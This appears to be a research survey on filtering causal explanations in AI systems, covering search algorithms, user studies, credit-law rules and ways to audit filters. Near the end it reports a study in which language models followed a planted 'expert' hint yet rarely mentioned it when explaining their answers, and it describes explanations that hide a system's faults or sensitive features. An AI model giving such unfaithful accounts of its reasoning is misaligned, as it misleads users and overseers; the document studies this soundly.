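A variable's parents are the variables that directly affect it. Listing extra parents only slowed the search, while leaving some out made the answers wrong. The search also finished sooner when links were missing, so a user could mistake the fault for efficiency. These experiments removed links, not variables, so applying the result to filters on variables is an inference. But the bottle example shows that the inference is reasonable, and it suggests that a filter should keep a variable when its relevance is uncertain.

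A system can still be too large to search without filtering first. In July 2025, Reyd and colleagues recommended removing some variables before the search if a system has more than a few thousand.

### Filtering inside the search

A designer can build relevance into the oracle, which determines what counts as a cause, or into the heuristic, which only affects what interventions the search tries next. An exhaustive search would therefore give the same answer with any heuristic.

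Reyd and colleagues tried to steer the search toward good explanations with a heuristic called "Occam", which favors interventions with little effect on the model. They chose it because people may prefer causes whose removal would leave the rest of the world much as it was. The heuristic did worse than choosing at random, and they concluded that finding causes and selecting good ones can be unrelated goals.

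An intervention that changes few variables is usually far from preventing the effect. In the bottle example, cancelling Suzy's throw alters three variables, more than any other single change (see the last column of the table of single changes), so a beam of three that ranks small changes first drops it. The search can still reach {SH} by making Suzy's rock miss. But it can cancel her throw only after cancelling Billy's, so it returns {ST, BT} instead of {ST}. With the same beam, the heuristic that counts variables equal to 1 returns both {SH} and {ST}.

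Changing the oracle is more principled, because it in effect changes the definition of a cause. Many proposed improvements to the Halpern-Pearl definition modify condition AC2, and Reyd and colleagues point out that their algorithms can use these modified definitions without other changes. For example, the oracle could count an intervention as successful only if it prevents the outcome and leads to a sufficiently normal world.

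This works well in one of the standard examples they use to check their algorithms. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that an assassin has not poisoned, and the drinker survives. The ordinary test returns the assassin's inaction and the antidote as a strange joint cause of the survival, because the drinker would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote. If the oracle rejects that world as too abnormal, the search finds no cause, which seems right for an event that needs no explanation.

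In the Suzy and Billy example, an oracle that rejects the abnormal world in which Billy misses also rejects {ST}. The search then continues to larger interventions, reaches a normal world in which nobody throws, and returns {ST, BT}. Rejecting a small cause can therefore let a larger one replace it. This can't happen when the filter comes after the search, because the search has already discarded the pair.

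Some methods restrict the changes a search may consider. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and causal constraints*, argue that many methods ignore dependencies between features in real data, and so suggest unrealistic or impractical changes. Constraints are useful when someone wants advice about what to change. But a search for actual causes needs some interventions that a search for advice should exclude, because the counterfactual world that makes Suzy's throw a cause is unrealistic.

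The search can also stop as soon as it finds a cause. This saves time and favors small causes, which are easy to state. In the attack model, however, the smallest cause is always that someone stole the key, that someone decrypted it, or both. Such a cause does little more than restate the question of how the attackers got the key.

### Filtering the causes afterwards

In the example with attacker 2, the full search returns six causes:

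- someone decrypted the key
- attacker 2 decrypted it
- attacker 2 had the passphrase
- attacker 2 had the encrypted key
- attacker 2 found the passphrase in a script and on the network
- attacker 2 found the encrypted key in a file and in a database

All six are correct, and a filter can now select among them without affecting whether they are causes. The selection can differ from person to person. Someone who wants to know who was responsible needs only the second item, while someone investigating how the passphrase leaked needs the fifth. The system can answer both from one search, whereas filtering the variables first might have required a new search for each person.

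The filter should keep or discard each joint cause as a whole. Attacker 2 had two ways to get the passphrase, and blocking only one would have left the other open. Shortening the fifth item to "attacker 2 found the passphrase in a script" would wrongly suggest that blocking that route alone would have stopped attacker 2 from getting it.

The filter should also use the witness. The last five causes count only because the test holds attacker 3's decryption at 0. Stopping attacker 2 would not have protected the key, because attacker 3 would have decrypted it instead. An administrator who wants to prevent the next breach needs to know this, but someone assigning responsibility for this one may not need to. Because the search returns a witness with each cause, a filter applied after the search can distinguish causes whose removal would have prevented the outcome from those that had a backup.

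Filtering afterwards means the system has to complete the search first. The ten-attacker search took just over a second because each run of the model only evaluated some simple equations. If each run were a one-second simulation, 60,000 runs would take almost 17 hours.

When outcomes depend on chance, the search takes even more computation, because the algorithm has to run each intervention many times to estimate how often the outcome happens. On the random models, a limited beam search typically needed about 200 runs without noise and 11,700 with it, using 50 runs for each intervention. Reyd and colleagues cut the number of runs by up to 37% in the attack model by using more runs on borderline interventions and fewer on clear ones. The method also needs a threshold for how rare the outcome must become before an intervention counts as preventing it. On the noisiest random models, lowering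 the threshold from 30% to 15% cut the share of models solved from about 70% to 37%, and a relevance filter applied after the search cannot correct such errors.

### Systems that search for relevant causes

Reyd and colleagues have since worked on relevance itself. *Finding Relevant Causes in Complex Systems* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses their beam search to find out why a simulated flock of agents collided with an obstacle. An agent that hits the obstacle merges with it, so the heuristic is the agents' distance from the obstacle's center, since agents farther away are closer to avoiding the collision. Unlike the "Occam" heuristic, this measures progress toward preventing the outcome. Reyd describes the paper as a framework for identifying causally relevant events, with a focus on the quality of explanations.

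*Open Multi-Scale Self-Explanations for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025), a summary of Samuel Reyd's doctoral research, lists the search algorithm and a mechanism for filtering causes by what matters to the user as separate contributions. It leaves combining them in one system to future work. Reyd's later conference paper, *In search of "normality"* (2026), is about producing relevant counterfactual explanations for complex behaviors.

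In a more everyday case, a smart home resident may ask why a room is cold, and a system with many devices has to answer quickly. *CIRCE* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2024) proposed looking for one cause of the fact in question instead of building a causal graph of the entire home. It approximates this cause with LIME, which scores how much each input influenced a prediction. In simulated homes, CIRCE gave relevant answers to various questions and coped well with more variables. It avoids a long list of causes, but a resident who finds its answer irrelevant has no alternatives.

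Houzé, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2021), in *Using Decentralized Conflict-Abduction-Negation in Policy-Making*, built relevance into the search in another way. Their method, D-CAN, came from work on smart homes in which each device has its own component with information about possible causes in its area. A search starts from a conflict, a fact that contradicts what someone expected or wanted. Each conflict has a number for its intensity. If someone complains of a low temperature, a coordinator sends the conflict to the temperature controller, which looks for a possible cause. The coordinator then sends that cause to whichever component has information about it.

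Each step back to a possible cause lowers the intensity, and the search drops any conflict whose intensity is too low. In an invented example from Houzé and colleagues, a car crash has an intensity of 50. The driver suggests that the car failed to stop (45), and the manufacturer checks for a software or mechanical fault (40 each) but finds neither. The coordinator then returns to the driver, who now mentions poor lighting (40), and queries the local authority about it.

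Without the falling intensity, the search might follow causes back indefinitely, for example from a car crash to the invention of the automobile. But the intensity measures how far back a cause is, not how useful it is. For someone revising traffic law, the most useful cause may be many steps back.

Their other invented example shows how to recover when the search ends too early. The search starts from a crime with an intensity of 50. The suspect had shared fake news, so the coordinator asks the social media company about it, but at an intensity of 45 the company does not consider the question important enough to justify investigating and disclosing private information. There are no other leads, so the coordinator repeats the search with an intensity of 80. The company now receives the question at 75 and reports a hate group. Houzé and colleagues present D-CAN as preliminary work, and neither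 example is a test on a real case.

### Where a language model could help

A language model could help with filtering because it has learned a lot about what people take for granted. It could guess that nobody needs to hear about gravity, even if no designer had written that rule. But it would probably also guess that a hit that never happened is irrelevant, so letting it remove variables before the search would be risky.

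Giving the model a finished list of causes and asking which one suits the listener would be safer. If it has to answer with an item from the list, it may choose poorly, but it can't invent a cause. Wording the answer needs more care. "Suzy broke the bottle before Billy could" is correct, but "Suzy and Billy broke the bottle" brings back the error that the search avoided, which is counting Billy as a cause. A program could check for this by extracting the causes from the finished sentence and comparing them with the item the model chose.

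A language model could also help simulate the listener. Zhou and colleagues used one this way to score directions to a hidden treasure. A system could test possible explanations in the same way if the user's goal were known.

### A procedure that filters twice

These results favor a loose filter before the search and a strict one after it:

1. **Record the question.** Note the outcome, the contrast, and whatever the listener has said about what they know and want.
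2. **Sort the variables.** Remove those that everyone takes for granted and that nothing else in the model affects, such as gravity. Let the search hold doubtful variables but not change them. Keep the rest as possible causes.
3. **Search for causes with the ordinary test.** Use a heuristic that measures progress toward preventing the outcome, and leave relevance out of it.
4. **Check the causes against all the variables.** Remove any part of a joint cause that turns out to be unnecessary.
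5. **Filter strictly.** Discard what the listener already knows, rank what is left by how much it would help them or reduce their surprise, and cite only the best one or two.
6. **Save the full list** with its witnesses, in case the listener asks a further question.

Step 4 is necessary because a narrow beam can return causes that are too large even if the filter was harmless. Özcan, Alrajeh and Craven describe a tool that could do step 4 for models with two-valued variables and no feedback loops. It checks whether a candidate is an actual cause and, if not, finds the smallest parts of it that are. Given {ST, BT} and the complete bottle model, it should return {ST}. Checking a few candidates takes much less computation than searching for all the causes. With 20 two-valued variables, testing one single-variable cause takes at most 2¹⁹ interventions, or about 524,000, because the other 19 variables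 can each be held fixed or left alone. The tool can also find all the causes without being given candidates, so for a small enough model it could replace steps 3 and 4.

In the bottle model, step 2 removes gravity and lets the search hold BH fixed but not change it. That leaves 54 possible interventions instead of 243. The search returns {ST} and {SH}, which describe two stages of the same process. For a listener who saw nothing, step 5 would probably select "Suzy threw a rock at it", because this also implies the hit. For a listener who saw both throws, it would select "Suzy's rock got there first".

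### What if no cause survives?

How the system should respond to an empty list depends on whether the search or the last filter produced it. If the search found nothing, the system should restore the variables it removed, allow the doubtful ones to change, and widen the beam. In the forest where either source of fire was enough, restoring the lightning lets the search find the joint cause. If any combination of changes would prevent an outcome, that outcome has at least one Halpern-Pearl cause. So if an exhaustive search of all the variables finds nothing, the model lacks a variable that mattered, and the system should tell the listener that it can't explain the event.

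If the search found causes but the last filter rejected them all, the system's model of what the listener knows or expected is probably wrong. The system can relax the filter a little and try again, as D-CAN does by raising the intensity. Before the filter becomes loose enough to let through irrelevant causes such as gravity, the system should ask what the listener expected instead. Someone who watched Suzy throw the rock and still asks why the bottle broke may have thought it was plastic, and if so, they need to hear that it was made of glass. If the listener has no particular expectation, the system can say that it found nothing unusual and offer the full list of causes.

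## Do filtered explanations help users, and what can they hide?

Users see only the causes that a filter keeps, unless they ask for the full list. In the few experiments on whether filters help, they have usually made people feel that they understand a system better, and some have helped people make better decisions or learn a task. There is much less evidence that filters improve people's actual understanding of the system. Some filters may satisfy users by removing the cause they most needed to know about.

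### Greying out what people consider irrelevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tested a relevance filter on people who were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. A classifier also labelled each review, and LIME highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label. Some of these words were odd. For example, the classifier wrongly labelled one positive review negative, partly because of words like "this" and "to". The filter greyed out words that people would consider irrelevant. To identify these words, the researchers asked people about ten sample reviews and trained a simple model to extend their answers to other words.

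In the first experiment, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews with either unfiltered explanations or explanations from a filter they had trained themselves. The filters made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people agreed with the classifier when it was wrong (over-reliance). But people with a filter found the system more useful and felt they understood it better. They also found the task more demanding, probably because they had to train the filter first.

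The second experiment had 161 participants and used one ready-made filter based on the majority opinion in the first experiment. The table shows the results for participants who judged randomly chosen reviews.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the classifier when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Other participants judged the 20 reviews from the first experiment, and the filter again made no significant difference to their accuracy. Lai and colleagues blame the choice of reviews, since two of the reviews had accounted for many of the mistakes in the first experiment. They may be right, but the evidence for the improvement comes from one comparison of about 80 people doing a fairly easy task.

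The filter probably helped by removing misleading words. When the classifier was wrong, 44% of the highlighted words pointed to the right answer with filtering, up from 36% without it. But the classifier had relied on many of the words that the filter greyed out. Participants therefore judged reviews better but saw less clearly why the classifier made its mistakes. They said they understood the classifier better, but Lai and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict what it would do.

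### Explaining only the difference

A filter can also keep only the reasons that separate the system's choice from the one a person would have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. A simulated AI recommended the right exercise 71% of the time, while people working alone chose it about 30% of the time.

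The ordinary explanation gave all the reasons for the recommendation. The contrastive explanation compared the recommendation with the exercise an average person would probably have chosen, and mentioned only the differences. The researchers predicted the average person's choice with a model trained on other people's answers. For example, if a character wants to lose weight and most people would suggest Pilates, the system might explain its recommendation of running by saying that running is a cardio exercise and Pilates is not.

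Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 with the system's help, then five more without it. The table shows their scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the system's wrong recommendations.

| What participants saw | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 32% | – |
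| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with their own choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation. But they were no more accurate while the system was helping them, and they followed its wrong recommendations just as often. Asking people for their own choice first gave the system an exact contrast, but they did not learn more, and they felt less competent and less free to decide. This suggests a system can often predict what its user expected without asking. The contrast with a random exercise did nearly as well as the predicted one on some measures, perhaps because every exercise on the list was fairly reasonable. The researchers tested learning only immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether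 it lasted.

A contrast can also make a bad recommendation look good. When the simulated system was wrong, it compared its recommendation with an even worse exercise. The explanation could then truthfully state an advantage of the recommended exercise without revealing that a third exercise was better than both. Given wrong recommendations of any kind, people chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, about half as often as people with no system.

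### Changing the system instead of the explanation

Designers can avoid hiding inputs if they leave the confusing ones out of the system. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers who might leave a telephone company and the other about medical signs of smoking. The researchers picked the five inputs that people understood best from among the most informative ones, and trained a classifier on those alone. They trained a second classifier on the five most informative inputs for comparison.

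Participants preferred the more understandable explanations significantly more often than chance when they saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, but the difference was not significant when they rated each explanation separately. The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Because the restricted classifier has only five inputs, an explanation that lists all five is complete. Restricting the inputs won't suit every system, since a good decision may require an input that people find hard to understand.

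### Liking an explanation and predicting the system

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured what people thought of a system's explanations and how well they could predict its decisions. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. One group saw counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third saw only the verdict. Participants predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases, seeing the answer after each, and then in 40 new cases without seeing the answers.

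| What participants saw | Predictions correct | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People predicted the app's verdicts better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but not significantly better than with causal explanations. They nevertheless found counterfactual explanations much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones, which scored slightly but not significantly lower than no explanation. Both kinds of explanation cited the same fact about John, so the extra trust had little to do with how well people could predict the app's verdicts.

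The result may depend on the task. In a later experiment with a similar app, people imagined that the data were their own and decided whether they would drive. This time, those who had seen counterfactual explanations made slightly more accurate decisions than those who had seen causal ones.

*ACTER* (2024) found a clearer gap between opinion and performance. Participants watched a simulated car crash on a highway and read explanations of what the driving program could have done differently. They rated these counterfactual explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable than explanations that suggested no actions, and felt more confident after reading them. But they were no better at diagnosing or correcting the program's failures. A company that tuned its filter using satisfaction ratings might learn little about whether its explanations worked.

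### How much has anyone tested?

Researchers have tested few explanation methods on people. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, which found that 21% of the papers had tested a method on users. Choudhury and colleagues add that only 7% compared different methods in a user study.

A newer count covers explainable AI as a whole. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject and identified only 128 (0.7%) that had tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" and "user feedback" but not for the common phrase "user study". They also mention a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about a fifth of which included an evaluation with users.

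Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations consisted only of asking participants whether they found a method explainable. The experiments on the driving program and the alcohol app show that participants' answers may not indicate whether the explanations helped.

### Mistaking a system's causes for causes in the world

A true explanation of a system's prediction can give users false beliefs about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including his education, his clothes and whether he had an office plant.

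One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too and also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each factor predicted salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom change it.

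In the first experiment, which had 93 participants, people who had seen the explanations recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups did. But their belief that the factors predicted salary was no stronger than that of people who had seen only the system's prediction. So the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary, not just about what correlates with one. The effect was small overall and was not significant for education or for public versus private sector work, probably because most people already thought these affected salary.

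The second experiment, with 271 participants, showed the same effect. This time, some participants were also told in a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Their recommendations were weaker and no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

The explanation about the office plant was true of the imaginary system, because owning a plant would have changed its prediction. The mistake was to conclude that buying a plant would change Tom's salary. A relevance filter might make such mistakes harder to notice. It would probably drop the office plant and keep a more believable factor, such as expensive clothes, although these are more likely an effect of a high salary than a cause. Users would then lose an obvious clue that the system had only learned correlations.

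### What different filters leave out

An explanation of a system's output is faithful if it accurately describes what led to that output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the film classifier calls a review negative because of the words "worst" and "to", and ignores the word "boring". Citing "to" would be faithful but implausible, and a relevance filter would remove it. If an earlier step had wrongly listed "boring" as a cause, the filter would keep it, leaving an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

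After filtering, the explanation might cite only "worst". That explanation is true, but it suggests that the classifier reads reviews much as a person would. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension between selecting reasons and describing a system faithfully. They say selection should help people process information, not deceive them, and leave for future research the question of when selection causes people to miss something important.

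A relevance filter is especially likely to hide a classifier's faults, because a fault is often the use of something that people think should not matter. Lai and colleagues therefore propose a filter for developers that would highlight the reasons developers find abnormal, which they note would in some cases be the reverse of a relevance filter. They also propose a filter for reasons that people can change, but they tested neither filter in their experiments.

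Other filters have different blind spots. The table applies four of them to a system that refuses loans.

| What the filter removes | What it could hide |
|---|---|
| Facts the applicant considers irrelevant | The system marked her down for using a certain web browser |
| Facts she cannot change | The system marked her down for her gender |
| Facts she already knows | The system marked her down for her age, which she didn't know it used |
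| Facts that are common | The system marked her down for living in an area where most applicants live |

The last row follows from Icard and colleagues' formula for causal strength. Suppose 80% of applicants live in the area, 20% have a low income, and the system refuses only people who meet both conditions. These are the same numbers as for the lamp that needed both switches, so low income scores 0.96 and the area 0.36. A filter that kept only the stronger cause would always leave out the area, however many people the system refused because of it.

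User feedback could make these omissions worse. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants preferred explanations that cited specific features such as annual income, especially when those features matched their expectations. A filter that learned from such preferences would tend to drop surprising causes. People may also trust a system more when an explanation leaves out features they would object to, as Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 with misleading explanations that omitted sensitive features such as race and gender.

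### Who chooses the reasons?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choosing which reasons to disclose can give a decision-maker unchecked power over the person affected. Any explanation that highlights some features leaves out others, and the data cannot determine which to highlight.

Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another year. To say which change is smaller, the lender has to compare dollars with years. It could look at how much income and time in a job vary among past applicants, but this would not show which change is easier for her. A better-paid job might mean moving away from her family, which the lender's model does not take into account.

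The lender could ask about her circumstances, but then she would have to reveal more about her private life to get a useful explanation. If it doesn't ask, it has to decide for her what matters. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because such explanations are meant to respect people's autonomy. The lender may also have its own interests and could, for example, choose reasons that discourage a complaint. The applicant would have no way to tell. Revealing every reason would reduce this power, but it might also expose a model that the lender wants to keep secret.

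US law limits the lender's choice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary on the regulation sets no fixed number, but says that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. It also requires lenders that use a scoring system to disclose every principal reason, even one such as the age of a car, which the applicant may not see as related to creditworthiness. A relevance filter that dropped such a reason because it would puzzle the applicant could therefore break the law.

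The rules still leave lenders some freedom. According to the commentary, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of everyone who applied. These comparisons can give different reasons, as in this invented case.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
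| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 32 | 30 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 5 points for her time in the job and 12 for her debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 15 points for her time in the job and 10 for her debt, so time in the job is the main reason. The lender does not have to say which comparison it used or explain how a factor counted against her, so a notice can just say "length of employment".

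EU law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessment had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

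The Court thus accepted that a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the law. It did not say which of many possible counterfactuals a company should choose, but it limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims this protection must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore examine what the company left out without making the whole model public.

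### Explanations that sound relevant but name no cause

Language models can write convincing reasons for their answers without first searching for causes, and those reasons may be unrelated to what produced the answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking them closely.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied cases in which the cause of an answer was known. Language models answered multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a certain option, always a wrong one, was correct. The three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the sentence than without it. So on most questions, they chose it only when the sentence was present.

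The models then had to explain their answers. Three of the four models tested attributed their answers to the expert's opinion in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Relevance can't justify these omissions, because users would surely want to know that a model had copied its answer from a supposed expert.

The omissions alone don't show what happens inside the model. Perhaps the process that writes the explanation has no access to the influence of the added sentence. Or perhaps this influence does affect the explanation, but the model doesn't mention it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence in the models' internal activity:

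- **Location.** Do a few components account for most of the effect?
- **Transfer.** If we copy activity from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining, does the explanation shift?
- **Recovery.** Can we find a pattern that encodes which option the expert supposedly chose, and does changing it affect the explanation?

Each test produced results that looked promising, but changing a model's internal activity can affect its explanation for reasons unrelated to the expert, so Eftekharizadeh gave each test its own control. In the strongest case, the researcher found a pattern that closely tracked which option the expert had named, and changing it had a large effect. The control was a pattern found the same way after scrambling the labels for the named option. Changing this meaningless pattern produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

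None of the results from the three main models showed that the explanation drew on the real cause. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the changes to its activity differed in size from the changes in the control, which makes the result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the question is still open. The three main models were also small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) and gave their explanations after answering, so the results may not apply to larger models or to reasoning written before the answer.

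Users can check a suspected cause without settling this question. They can apply the but-for test by removing the sentence about the expert and asking the model again. If the answer changes repeatedly when they do this, the sentence made a difference, regardless of the model's explanation.

### Checking a filter

The unfiltered list that the system saves for further questions is also worth keeping for auditors, especially if it records which version of the model made the decision. Without the list, an auditor could not tell whether the filter removed a fault or the search never found it. The applicant doesn't have to see the whole list. An authority or a court could examine it, much as the EU ruling provides for trade secrets.

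**A filtered explanation should include the filter's rule.** For example, it could read, "These are the two changes that seem easiest for you to make. Four other facts also affected the decision." The applicant would then know that the list was incomplete and why. Greying out causes instead of deleting them, as Lai and colleagues did, has the same advantage. If the system learned only correlations, the explanation should include that too, as Tešić and Hahn's note did.

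**Users should be able to ask for more.** A button that offers several technical kinds of explanation may not help much. In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue that users can't be expected to know which kind would answer their question. They suggest that people ask in ordinary language and let a language model choose the method. They have not yet tested this on users, and the model could choose badly. Even a good system can't help people who don't realize that something is missing, so some causes should bypass the filter. Asher and colleagues already require this for prejudicial factors, and the same rule could cover anything the developers did not intend the system to use.

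**Developers can test whether a filter hides a cause by planting one.** They can make a test copy of the loan system that refuses anyone who applied on a Tuesday, then run each application twice, once dated Tuesday and once dated another day. If only the Tuesday version is refused, the day was a cause of the refusal, and they can check whether the explanation mentions it.

| Unfiltered list | Filtered explanation | Where to look for the problem |
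|---|---|---|
| Includes Tuesday | Mentions Tuesday | No problem found |
| Includes Tuesday | Omits Tuesday | The filter after the search |
| Omits Tuesday | Omits Tuesday | The search, or a filter before it |
| Omits Tuesday | Mentions Tuesday | The step that puts the explanation into words |

The developers should run the same test on the original system, where the day makes no difference. If the explanations mention Tuesday there too, their success on the test copy means little. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels served a similar purpose.

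The developers should plant more than one cause, because different filters hide different things. A filter that favors surprising causes might pass the Tuesday test and still hide a bias against an area where most applicants live. So the developers should also plant a common cause, a cause the applicant can't change, and a cause she knows about but wouldn't expect to count.
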